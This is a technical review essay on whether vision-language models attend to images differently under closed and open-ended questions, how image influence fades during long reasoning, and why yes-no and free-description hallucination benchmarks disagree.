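On V\*, accuracy rose steadily as the multiplier increased, which supports a causal effect. But with about 300 questions, the gains amount to only five to nine more correct answers. Whether that exceeds chance depends on how many answers changed in total. A net gain of eight would be convincing if it came from eight corrections and no new errors, but not if it came from 20 corrections and 12 new errors. The larger multipliers add little independent evidence because they use the same questions.

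On GQA, 1.3 points is about 130 of 10,000 questions, probably too many to be chance. Raising total attention adds only 0.2 points, or about 20 questions. For general questions about photographs, then, the efficient view holds up well on the amount of attention.

Steering attention towards the box raised accuracy more on these questions, but it also gives the model the target's location, taken from human annotation, which a normal run doesn't provide. The open-ended version supplies only the size of the increase in attention. When the target is a tiny object in a large photograph, finding it is much of the task, so raising attention in the right box does some of the searching for the model. A similar pointer would help a person too, however the question was worded.

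Steering the open-ended questions towards the same boxes would show whether the benefit is specific to closed ones. If open-ended accuracy also rose by two or three points, the experiment would not be evidence of a problem specific to closed questions. Steering towards a wrong box of the same size would be another useful control. Fan and colleagues report neither test.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show why such controls matter. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B four photographs in a grid and forced 100 attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights within each layer) to attend either to the photograph with the right answer or to one of the wrong ones. They measured how strongly those heads could steer the model by the difference in the right answer's probability between the two conditions.

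The heads they had selected for attending to relevant regions steered the model no better than random heads from the same layers. Some random sets changed the probability by as much as 0.84. This steering was nearly all-or-nothing, whereas Fan and colleagues applied modest multipliers to all heads, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. But forcing attention onto the answer can work through heads with no special role in finding it, so an improvement under steering doesn't show that misplaced attention caused the original error.

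Raising total attention doesn't hint at where to look, so it avoids the problem of the added clue. Its gains on V\* are the best evidence that too little attention to the image can hurt answers to closed questions. But those gains rest on only a handful of answers, and an open-ended control would be valuable here too.

### Training a prompt to restore attention

Fan and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't need the target's location when the model answers. They added eight learned tokens to each closed prompt, between the question and the instruction. A learned token takes up a place in the input like a word, but training sets its vector directly, so it needn't correspond to any word. The model's own weights stayed fixed, so training adjusted only about 60,000 numbers.

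Training used 10,000 examples, each in all three formats. It aimed to make the model answer correctly and to make its attention on closed questions resemble its attention on the open-ended version, both in total and in distribution across the image. Examples counted for more when the model was confident in the right answer, because its attention was then more likely to be a good guide.

The tokens did move attention back towards the image and the target, and inconsistency on GQA generally fell. The table gives the change in score on six tests, in percentage points:

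| Model | RealWorldQA | MMMU-Pro | HallusionBench | POPE | HRBench8k | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| GLM4.1V-9B | 0.0 | −0.8 | +3.8 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.7 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.1 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

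Scores on MME, which uses a different scale, rose for all five models. That brings the total to 27 gains, 5 losses and 3 ties. The average gain on the other six tests was about 0.65 points.

V\* scores improved for every model, as the theory predicts for questions about small details. But the published scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 233, which would mean each model gained only one to seven answers. Qwen2.5-VL lost more answers than that on HallusionBench. Its score fell from 71.5% to 68.8%, which fits a loss of 26 answers out of 951. It fell further, to about 65.5%, in the other versions Fan and colleagues tried, which put the tokens in a different position or weighted all training examples equally. This loss is awkward for the theory because HallusionBench is meant to detect models that rely on their expectations instead of the picture. The other four models improved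 on HallusionBench, so the loss may be specific to Qwen2.5-VL.

Any extra training could have raised scores by teaching the model to handle closed prompts, whatever happened to its attention. To check this, Fan and colleagues retrained the tokens for Qwen2.5-VL without the goal of matching attention. They also varied the number of tokens. The averages below cover RealWorldQA, MMMU-Pro, POPE and V\*:

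| Version | Average score | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.45 | |
| 8 tokens, full training | 64.03 | +1.58 |
| 8 tokens, no attention matching | 62.61 | +0.16 |
| 4 tokens, full training | 62.39 | −0.06 |
| 12 tokens, full training | 62.90 | +0.45 |
| 16 tokens, full training | 62.72 | +0.27 |

Fan and colleagues conclude from the third row that matching attention is the main reason for the improvement. But using 4, 12 or 16 tokens removed most or all of the gain, even though the training still matched attention. It is hard to see why restoring attention should help only with eight tokens. Some of the difference probably comes from variation between training runs, and eight scored best of the four on these same tests.

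The gain also depends on which tests are averaged. The average leaves out HallusionBench and HRBench8k, both of which are scored as percentages. Including them would reduce the eight-token gain from about 1.6 points to 0.6. Repeating the training several times and reporting the spread would show whether the remaining gain is more than noise.

Gemma3's results complicate the explanation further. The training penalises any difference in total attention, in either direction, so matching would have lowered Gemma3's attention to the image on yes-no questions where it was higher than in open-ended form. Its scores still rose on all three yes-no tests, so a general increase in attention to the image can't explain the improvement.

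### Is attention the "principal cause"?

Attention is the main cause only if it accounts for most of the errors that come from closing a question. Fan and colleagues measured the link between format and attention and the link between attention and accuracy, but both links can be real and still explain only a small part of the total effect.

By a rough estimate, steering attention to the target's box recovers 15% to 30% of the accuracy a model loses when questions are closed, while raising total attention recovers at most about 4%. Suppose a model answers 60% of open-ended GQA questions correctly and fails at least one of the two closed versions of 15% of those. It then loses an average of 4.5 points of accuracy per closed format if the failures in the two formats never overlap, and 9 points if they overlap completely. Steering recovered about 1.3 points, and raising total attention recovered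 0.2.

The 60% is an assumption, and the inconsistency and steering tests used different samples. The calculation also treats every point gained by steering as a recovered loss, although some gains may have been on questions the model also got wrong in open-ended form. On the other hand, if much of the apparent loss comes from lucky guesses and bad rewrites, 1.3 points could be a large share of a smaller real effect. The published results are consistent with attention being one modest cause among several, but they don't establish that it is the main one.

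Studies that measure models' answers rather than their attention also give mixed results. *V-FAT* (2026) tests models on images that conflict with what the text suggests or with the model's priors. In multiple choice, 59.0% of answers followed the image and 31.9% followed the misleading text or prior. In open-ended form, 49.5% followed the image, 17.1% followed the misleading text or prior, and 33.3% were wrong in some other way.

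Judged by the first figure in each format, models stayed closer to the image in multiple choice. But a list of options leaves little room for other errors, which made up only about 9% of the multiple-choice answers. Among answers that followed either the image or the bias, 35% followed the bias in multiple choice and 26% in open-ended questions. So options seem to make both the answer shown in the image and the expected answer more likely, and a single attention score can't show both effects.

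Models also misplace attention on open-ended questions. Guo and colleagues used only short-answer questions and found that when a model answered incorrectly, its attention was often scattered over the background. All 14 models whose attention could be measured attended more to the target after reading earlier questions about the same photograph. In one example, the share of attention inside the target's box rose from 2.5% to 18.4%.

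They then cut off the earlier questions' access to the image, but kept their text visible and left the current question's access intact. Attention on the target fell in all 14 models, and so did accuracy, by an average of 1.8 points. Unlike steering towards a box, this doesn't tell the model where the target is, so it is better evidence that attention on the target and accuracy go together. It still doesn't prove that one causes the other, because blocking the earlier questions also removes any visual information the model would have taken from them directly.

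Even in this experiment, more attention to the target didn't guarantee better answers. Asking questions together raised attention on the target in all 14 models, but their combined accuracy was lower than when they answered each question alone. Guo and colleagues traced some of this drop to a later stage, when the model attended to the wrong question while writing its answer. Similarly, a model answering a closed question could find the helmet, see that it is light blue and then choose the wrong option.

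No one seems to have directly replicated or rebutted *Tinted Frames* as of November 2026. Its results cover five open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Researchers could repeat the inconsistency test on proprietary models through their ordinary interfaces, but the attention measurements require access to a model's weights. The easiest way to check whether the gap between formats persists at scale would be to test larger open-weight models, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that Guo and colleagues used.

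## Do long open-ended answers stay tied to the image?

The open-ended questions that drew more attention to the image in *Tinted Frames* needed only a word or two in reply. For longer answers, one line of research finds that the image contributes more when a model explains its answer than when it gives only the answer, but another finds that the image matters less as the answer gets longer. These findings can both be true, because a model reasoning at length seems to use the image directly for its first few dozen tokens and then work mostly from what it has written. Relying on that text does little harm if it is right and detailed enough, but models often fail to detect errors in it.

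### The image's share of answers and explanations

Parcalabescu and Frank applied their MM-SHAP method, which divides the credit for a prediction between image and text, to four 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. The models either answered a question and then explained the answer, or reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives the image's share of the credit, averaged over three sets of free-form questions and over multiple-choice tasks in which the model picks the right caption.

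| Model | Answer: free-form | Answer: multiple choice | Explanation afterwards: free-form | Explanation afterwards: multiple choice | Step by step: free-form | Step by step: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 12% | 12% | 38% | 29% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 4% | 4% | 30% | 15% | 28% | 25% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 9% | 16% | 13% | 17% | 16% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 13% | 17% | 15% | 18% | 16% |

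The format made almost no difference to how much the answers themselves relied on the image, whose share was at most two points higher in free-form answers than in multiple choice. The two formats covered different questions, with only 100 examples from each dataset, so gaps this small could easily be noise.

Parcalabescu and Frank emphasise the contrast between answers and explanations. Text supplied at least 84% of the credit for answers on every dataset, and the image's share rose by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained themselves. The large increases came from the two models built on the Mistral language model. The image's share rose by only 1 to 3 points in mPLUG-Owl3, the newest and most accurate of the four models. Step-by-step reasoning usually gave the image a slightly larger share than explaining afterwards, though not in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's free-form answers.

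Format may matter more for explanations than for answers. When BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral explained an answer they had already given, the image's share was 9 and 15 points higher, respectively, for free-form questions than for multiple choice. But the format may not be the cause, because explaining a choice between two captions is a different task from explaining why a horse is brown.

On GQA, BakLLaVA relied more on the image when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly, but it was much less accurate. The image's share rose from 10% to 40%, while the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%.

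### The original measurements of fading

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measured the image's influence one token at a time. They had LLaVA describe photographs. At each point in the description, they compared the model's predictions for the next token with and without the image, keeping the prompt and the words already written the same. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the Hellinger distance between them is

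H(p, q) = √( ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

The distance between the model's predictions with and without the image is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose that early in a description the model gives "helmet" a probability of 0.8 and "hat" 0.2 with the image, and the reverse without it. The distance is 0.45. If, later on, two candidate words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with the image and 0.5 each without it, the distance is only 0.07.

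On average, the distance shrank as the descriptions grew longer, and the model mentioned more nonexistent objects later in them. *CRoPS* (2026) repeated the measurement and also found a steep decline. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) found that both this distance and attention to the image dropped sharply as models reasoned about MMMU exam questions. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, showed the same drop.

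The decline is uneven, however. *NoLan* (2026) measured the gap between the two predictions at each of the first 13 tokens, using a different formula, KL divergence. The gap was 1.36 at the first token, 0.53 at the second, 0.97 at the third and 0.42 at the thirteenth. Most of the fall came right after the first token, and some later tokens depended on the image more than earlier ones did.

Grammar explains part of this unevenness. Favero and colleagues point out that once a model has written "peanut", it can predict "butter" without the image. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) examines a LLaVA caption in which the image mattered more at the start of each sentence than later in it. Average reliance on the image over a whole answer therefore depends on the mix of words as well as on length.

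The same mix of words makes some findings look stronger than they are. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) found that about 95% of hallucinations were within three tokens of a token that hardly depended on the image. But if words such as "the" and "of" count as tokens of this kind, most correct object names will be close to one too.

### Why the image's influence fades

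One cause is dilution. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a score s, and the image's share of the attention is

Σ eˢ over image tokens / (Σ eˢ over image tokens + Σ eˢ over text tokens).

As an answer gets longer, the number of image tokens stays fixed while the number of text tokens sharing the attention grows. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) notes that the average attention weight per token is 1/n when there are n tokens, so the image's total tends to shrink as n grows. If every token had the same score, an image of 256 tokens with a 44-token prompt would get 85% of the attention at the start, 43% after 300 tokens of answer, and 20% after 1,000.

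Real models usually start with a lower image share. *Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that text tokens scored about 2.5 times as high as image tokens on average when Qwen3-VL-8B began its answer. Dilution makes the image's influence likely to fade, but the model recalculates the scores for every token, so it can still raise the image's weight when the next token depends on a visual detail.

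The other cause is that the model also predicts each word from those it has already written. After writing "a kitchen with a stove and a", it can predict "fridge" without using the image. If there is a fridge, the weaker dependence on the image does no harm. Favero and colleagues similarly note that fading needn't be a problem when the text already contains all the relevant information from the image.

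*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length alone makes models invent things. The researchers had three older models describe 500 photographs, both whole and cropped to about a third of their area. Invented objects appeared earlier in the descriptions of the cropped photographs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model starts inventing when it runs out of things it can recognise but the description still seems incomplete.

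Adding two sentences of description to the prompt also made invented objects appear earlier. Dilution could explain that result, because the prompt was longer, but it can't easily explain the effect of cropping, which added no text.

### How both findings can hold

Parcalabescu and Frank's results seem to conflict with the measurements of fading because the two methods measure different things. Parcalabescu and Frank found that explanations depend on the image more than one-word answers do, but if the first token depends on the image most, the reverse should be true. They used MM-SHAP, which compares the image with the words of the prompt and gives no share to the words the model has already written. Favero and colleagues measured how much the prediction changes without the image, given all the words so far.

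An invented example shows how the image's share can rise while its influence falls:

| What the model writes | Contribution of the image | Contribution of the prompt | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Early word of an explanation | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Late word of an explanation | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |

The late word hardly depends on the image or the prompt, because the words before it already make it likely. But MM-SHAP rescales each token's contributions before averaging, so the late word counts as much as the early one. The explanation's image share is 50%, twice that of the one-word answer, even though the image contributes less to each of its words.

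The example shows that the findings are compatible, but Parcalabescu and Frank averaged over each explanation, so their results don't show whether the image's contribution fell along the way. Favero and colleagues also measured a different kind of text, descriptions rather than explanations. There is evidence of fading in newer reasoning models too, while the large rise in the image's share was found in two models released by January 2024.

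The counting experiment by Osaka and colleagues shows signs of both patterns. Only the step-by-step answers needed direct attention to the image while the model was writing. Blocking that attention from the 32nd token onwards reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it from the first token, and blocking it from the 64th had little effect. Longer answers therefore made more direct use of the image than short ones, but mostly near the beginning.

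### Forgetting the image or taking notes

Once a model has copied the lengths and angles from a geometry diagram, it may be able to solve the problem without the diagram. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on QVQ-72B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They first excluded the 30.9% of maths problems that the model could answer without the image. On the rest, they interrupted its reasoning at one of eight points, removed the image and had it finish from the text it had already written.

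The model scored 43.1% with the image available throughout and 40.9% when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages, which they call "visual forgetting". But the result would be the same if the model had already written down what it needed from the image. The test shows when the image stops being necessary, but it doesn't show whether looking at it again would help.

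*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting the image again at four points during the reasoning of three models. Attention to the image jumped each time, and accuracy ended about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. The reasoning text had evidently left out some useful information from the image, but most answers didn't depend on it.

Models also mention checking the image less often as their reasoning goes on. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided each chain of reasoning into ten parts and used GPT-4.1 to identify remarks such as "Let me double-check the image". These declined steadily, while remarks questioning the reasoning peaked in the middle. Such remarks are weak evidence of image use, because a model can say it is checking the image without using it, or use it without saying so. When Jin and colleagues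 hid essential details behind a mosaic, the models made more remarks of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer.

### When step-by-step reasoning hurts

Step-by-step reasoning helps with some visual questions and hurts with others. Jin and colleagues compared direct and step-by-step answers on 12 kinds of task. Step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.1 points in maths, 2.9 in science and 4.9 on questions about several images. It lowered accuracy by 4.8 points in counting, 4.6 in locating objects and 3.3 on questions that combine an image with general knowledge. With several images, models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions, so relying on written descriptions can work well.

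Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, kept the format fixed. They used 13 multiple-choice tests of spatial reasoning and changed only whether the prompt asked for reasoning first. They also replaced the images with plain gray ones, and in one version added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then the right answer. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

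| Prompt | With images | Gray images | Corrected retention | Chose "cannot determine" on gray images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.7% | 38.6% | −0.01 | 76.4% |
| Step by step | 59.7% | 37.5% | −0.07 | 43.4% |

Once the images were removed, the model did no better than chance (38.8%) under either prompt. Reasoning lowered its accuracy by three points, but there is no sign that it made the answers less dependent on the images. The model could have used the images just as much and reasoned its way to worse answers.

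The last column shows that, with nothing to see, the model was much more likely to pick a definite answer if it reasoned first. Another model, ViGoRL, described a cave entrance below some trees in a blank gray image and gave coordinates for it. Written reasoning can therefore invent visual details that the image lacks, but these results don't show how often it overrides what a real image contains.

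Other teams had trained eight models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason. On the gray images, seven of them scored above chance, with a corrected retention of 0.11 to 0.23, and the eighth scored below chance. The reasoning training may have taught the models to guess better from the text, which is a separate effect from writing a longer answer.

Step-by-step prompts had little effect on the GPT models that Kancheti and colleagues tested, changing the average accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of GPT-5 by between −1.2 and +0.5 points. One possible explanation is the length of the reasoning, which was about 350 characters for GPT-5-mini compared with 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. None of these is a current leading model.

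Attention can change before the model has written anything. In *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the last token of the question while models read text in photographs. Prompts that asked for reasoning lowered attention on the relevant region relative to the rest of the image, and accuracy fell too. The answer hadn't started, so neither dilution nor the model's own words can explain the drop. Most of the wrong answers they examined still described the picture largely correctly, so the models often went wrong after perceiving it accurately.

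### Trusting what it wrote

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) planted a false statement about the image at the start of a model's reasoning. In one example, the question asks for the colour of a person's cap, which is black in the image but red in the planted statement. They tested ten open-weight reasoning models and, for each model, counted only the questions it answered correctly both without a planted statement and with a true one.

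On photographs, the models recovered and gave the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 94% after a neutral opening sentence. Recovery ranged from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B, and was higher on average for charts (69%) and maths problems shown as images (78%). When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description containing the same fact, average recovery rose to 86%. The models could therefore correct a false statement, but they were much worse at doing so from a picture than from text.

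Fading can't explain this, because the false statement came at the start, before the reasoning had grown long. The models also kept attending to the image. In 9 of 12 comparisons, attention to the image did not clearly differ between cases where the model recovered and cases where it accepted the false statement. Increasing image attention in two models changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

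Training worked better. Examples of checking a false statement against the image raised InternVL3.5-8B's recovery across all three kinds of question from 61% to 88%, while similar examples with true statements raised it only to 70%.

These figures measure what happens after an error, not how often models make one. A model that sees a black cap would rarely write "red" on its own. But a long answer contains more statements, so there are more chances for a mistake, and each mistake can affect the text that follows.

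### Varying length within one format

Several studies have varied the length of the reasoning on the same questions. Tian and colleagues stopped models at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell, ending more than two points below its peak on MMStar and HallusionBench. They also found that 55% of one model's errors involved misreading the image, and that in about a third of those cases the model had the right answer at an earlier stopping point. That last figure is generous because it includes lucky guesses at any of the stops, and it leaves out questions that longer reasoning corrected.

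Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, varied the length of models' reasoning in several ways, including by shifting a model's internal vectors towards those typical of long or short reasoning. As reasoning got longer, accuracy again tended to rise and then fall, and it peaked at shorter lengths on tasks that mainly required perception. Leaving the reasoning section empty also lowered these models' accuracy. However, shifting the vectors may change more than length, and accuracy alone doesn't measure reliance on the image.

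In a more direct test, researchers would ask the four-option helmet question and randomly assign the length of the model's reasoning, from none to several hundred tokens, because models may write more when a question is hard. The model would always finish by choosing an option, so chance accuracy and scoring would be the same at every length. Researchers would replace the light blue helmet in the image with a red one, either before the model starts or halfway through its reasoning.

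If the early replacement changes the answer equally often at every length, long answers depend on the image as much as short ones. If the late replacement has little effect, the model is relying on the text it has already written. Long reasoning would reduce reliance on the image only if the early replacement also changed fewer answers as length increased. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text instead of reasoning would show how much of that reduction comes from dilution.

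Repeating the test with yes-no and open-ended versions would separate the effect of length from that of format. If the formats still differed when the reasoning was equally long, that would be evidence that format matters. If the difference disappeared, the apparent advantage or disadvantage of open-ended questions would come mostly from how much the model writes.

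## Why do yes-no tests and free descriptions give different hallucination scores?

Yes-no tests and free descriptions count different mistakes. In a yes-no test, researchers choose which objects to ask about, and the model makes a mistake if it says an absent object is present or a present one is absent. When it writes a description, the model chooses which objects to mention, so it can avoid mistakes by writing less. The scores also differ because of bias toward answering yes, incorrect labels, and the choice of absent objects to ask about.

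### One picture, three scores

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares three common tests on a photograph of a shop display full of bananas. When asked about four objects one at a time, a model correctly said that there was a banana but no person, apple or orange. When asked to describe the photograph in detail, it added apples and oranges and said the display would appeal to customers.

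The one-at-a-time questions follow POPE, the test that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. POPE normally asks six questions about each of 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 classes of everyday object. Three questions are about present objects and three about absent ones. The absent objects can be random, popular (the most common in the collection) or adversarial (those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph). The main score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of present objects that get a "yes":

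F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

CHAIR, which dates from 2018, searches a description for the names of the 80 classes and their synonyms. It gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR-I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = descriptions with at least one invented object / all descriptions.

THRONE gives the description to three language models instead. It asks each of them, in three wordings, whether the text implies that an object is in the image, and it counts the result only if all nine answers agree. It then calculates precision and recall for each class, averages them and combines them in a way that gives precision more weight:

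F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

Applied to this one photograph, and treating the banana as the only listed object present, the three tests give very different results:

| Test | What it finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| POPE-style questions | Four right answers | F1 of 100% |
| CHAIR | Banana, apple, orange and person, three of them invented | CHAIR-I of 75% |
| THRONE | Banana, apple and orange, two of them invented | Precision of 33%, F0.5 of 38% |

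CHAIR counts a person even when a description mentions only imagined customers, because "customers" is on its list of synonyms for "person". For the same reason, it can count a toilet seat as a chair. Based on a hand check of 165 descriptions, Kaul and colleagues estimate that CHAIR misclassifies 8.8% of objects and THRONE 4.3%.

CHAIR also misses objects. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, listed the objects in 100 captions by hand and found that this kind of matching had detected only 59% of them. CHAIR doesn't count an invented lighthouse, for example, because lighthouses aren't among the 80 classes. It also doesn't penalise a model for leaving objects out. As Kaul and colleagues point out, a model could correctly name one object in one photograph, describe every other photograph as "A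 natural scene" and get a perfect score.

### Do the tests rank models in the same order?

Kaul and colleagues tested 11 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on both POPE (yes-no questions) and THRONE (free descriptions). The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, which is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a fairly strong positive one. This result doesn't support the paper's stronger statement that the two kinds of hallucination are often anti-correlated.

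Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in data and scoring rather than format. POPE uses fewer photographs than THRONE, asks about fewer classes and weights precision and recall equally. When Kaul and colleagues asked yes-no questions about all the classes THRONE covers, the correlation rose to 0.4.

They also compared older and newer versions of three model families. The newer versions generally did better on POPE, but their THRONE scores on COCO fell:

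| Older and newer version | THRONE on COCO | THRONE on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter v2 and v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Kaul and colleagues describe the declines as small, and two families' were, but LLaVA lost almost 10 points. On Objects365, which has more classes and wasn't used to train these models, no family declined. So improving on yes-no questions didn't generally make descriptions worse. The losses may be specific to COCO, which many of the models had seen in training.

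The main evidence that the formats agree comes from Li and colleagues, who created POPE and compared yes-no answers with captions for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and five of them appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP also answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034.

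That agreement is weak evidence about hallucination, because a caption mentions only a few objects, so most denied objects would be missing from it anyway, and most of the objects it does mention are really there. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for the invented objects, which are the ones that matter here. By CHAIR-I, 7% to 9% of the objects in MiniGPT-4's captions were invented, which would be about 70 to 95 of the 1,034. The 73 objects that got no "yes" could include most of the invented ones or none of them. Some of the 73 may not have been denied, because *ReCo* (2025) found that MiniGPT-4 often gives neither a "yes" nor a "no". InstructBLIP's result is clearer. At its CHAIR-I of about 2.5%, its captions would contain about 17 invented objects, and it answered "yes" to all of them.

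### Asking about all 80 objects

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, but most of the 80 object classes are absent from any given photograph. Kaul and colleagues therefore made POPE-C, which has a question about every class for every photograph. LLaVA-1.5's F1 fell from 86.1 on POPE to 69.7 on POPE-C, and LLaVA-1.3's fell from 73.0 to 14.3.

A change in the mix of questions can lower F1 this much even if the model is no more likely to get any given question wrong. Let f be the share of absent objects that get a "yes", and π the share of questions that are about present objects. Then

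P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

In POPE, π is one half, so the published precision and recall determine f, which is 20% for LLaVA-1.5 and 71% for LLaVA-1.3. If an average photograph contains three of the 80 classes, POPE-C has almost 26 questions about absent objects for every question about a present one. With R and f unchanged, precision would then fall from 82% to 15% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 58% to 5% for LLaVA-1.3.

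| | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on POPE | 86.1 | 73.0 |
| Expected F1 on POPE-C with the same error rates | 26 | 10 |
| Actual F1 on POPE-C | 69.7 | 14.3 |

The larger number of absent objects is therefore more than enough to explain both falls. LLaVA-1.5 did far better than expected, so it must have wrongly said yes to about 2% of absent objects, compared with 20% in POPE. If five classes were present instead of three, the expected scores would be 37 and 16. LLaVA-1.5 would still have scored well above its expected score, and the change in the mix of present and absent objects would explain nearly all of LLaVA-1.3's fall.

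LLaVA-1.5's error rate dropped because most of the added objects are easy to rule out. The choice of absent objects makes a large difference in the original POPE results reported in *RePOPE*, the corrected-label study by Neuhaus and Hein (2025). InternVL2.5-8B wrongly answered "yes" for 48 of 1,500 random absent objects, 218 popular ones and 346 adversarial ones.

Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. This is true of the number of mistakes per photograph, since LLaVA-1.5 would wrongly agree that about 1.8 objects are present and LLaVA-1.3 about 36, but not of the chance of a mistake on each question, at least for LLaVA-1.5. The choice of objects also affects description scores. When Kaul and colleagues scored descriptions only on objects sampled as in POPE, the average F0.5 rose by 11 to 12 points.

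### Naming an object and agreeing to it

The two LLaVA versions show that a model can behave very differently when it names objects itself than when a question names them. The estimates below come from the published precision and recall on COCO, again assuming that each photograph contains three of the 80 classes.

| Model | Present objects it mentions | Absent objects it mentions | Present objects it agrees to | Absent objects it agrees to |
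|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

When asked whether each of 77 absent objects is in the image, LLaVA-1.3 answers yes for almost half of them, but it invents only about one object in every two descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 does much better than LLaVA-1.3 on the yes-no questions but worse on the descriptions.

A yes-no question makes the model choose between two words, while in a description it chooses each word from its whole vocabulary. An object that would get a "yes" will therefore usually go unmentioned in a description. But a description can also include an object that the model would say is absent if asked, because the objects already mentioned make others that often appear with them more likely to follow, particularly once the image has less influence on the next word.

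Datta and Sundararaman looked for this effect in captions of 2,000 photographs. For 20% of the objects LLaVA invented, and 16% of those mPLUG-Owl invented, the caption had already mentioned something that appears with that object more often than with any other in the training data. These figures need a baseline, because people are probably what appears most often with many objects, so some matches would occur even if the earlier words had no influence.

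*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 COCO photographs and then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. Deleting the objects for which it answered no lowered CHAIR-S, the share of captions with an invented object, by 13 points to 36.0%. It also lowered CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, by 5 points to 9.3%. For every 100 objects mentioned, that means deleting about 5.5 of the 14.3 invented ones, so the model answered no for nearly four in ten of its invented objects and yes for the rest.

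The researchers take this as a sign that a specific question reduces the influence of language priors. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a model that denied the presence of a dining table and a potted plant it had mentioned in its own caption. But the questions in the LLaVA-1.5 experiment covered only invented objects, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have removed all of them from its captions. Asking about the correctly mentioned objects as well would show whether the model was distinguishing them from the invented ones, and repeating the questions without the photograph would show whether it needed the image to do so.

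### What each test leaves out

Some models make few false claims because they make few claims at all. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fabrication, claiming that an absent object is present, from omission, missing or denying a present one. CHAIR counts only fabrications. POPE and THRONE count both, but an omission in THRONE may just be an object that the model recognized and left out of its description.

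Si and colleagues argue that missing an object that is there and reporting one that isn't have different causes. In one example, a model said there was no spoon in someone's hand even though its attention was on the spoon. In another, it identified part of a toilet as a sink, probably because toilets and sinks often appear together in training images. They also found that, whether or not the object was there, increasing attention to the regions that already had the most made the model say "yes" more often, while increasing attention to the regions that had little made it say "no" more often. Such a change reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it can look like an improvement on a test that mostly detects the first kind.

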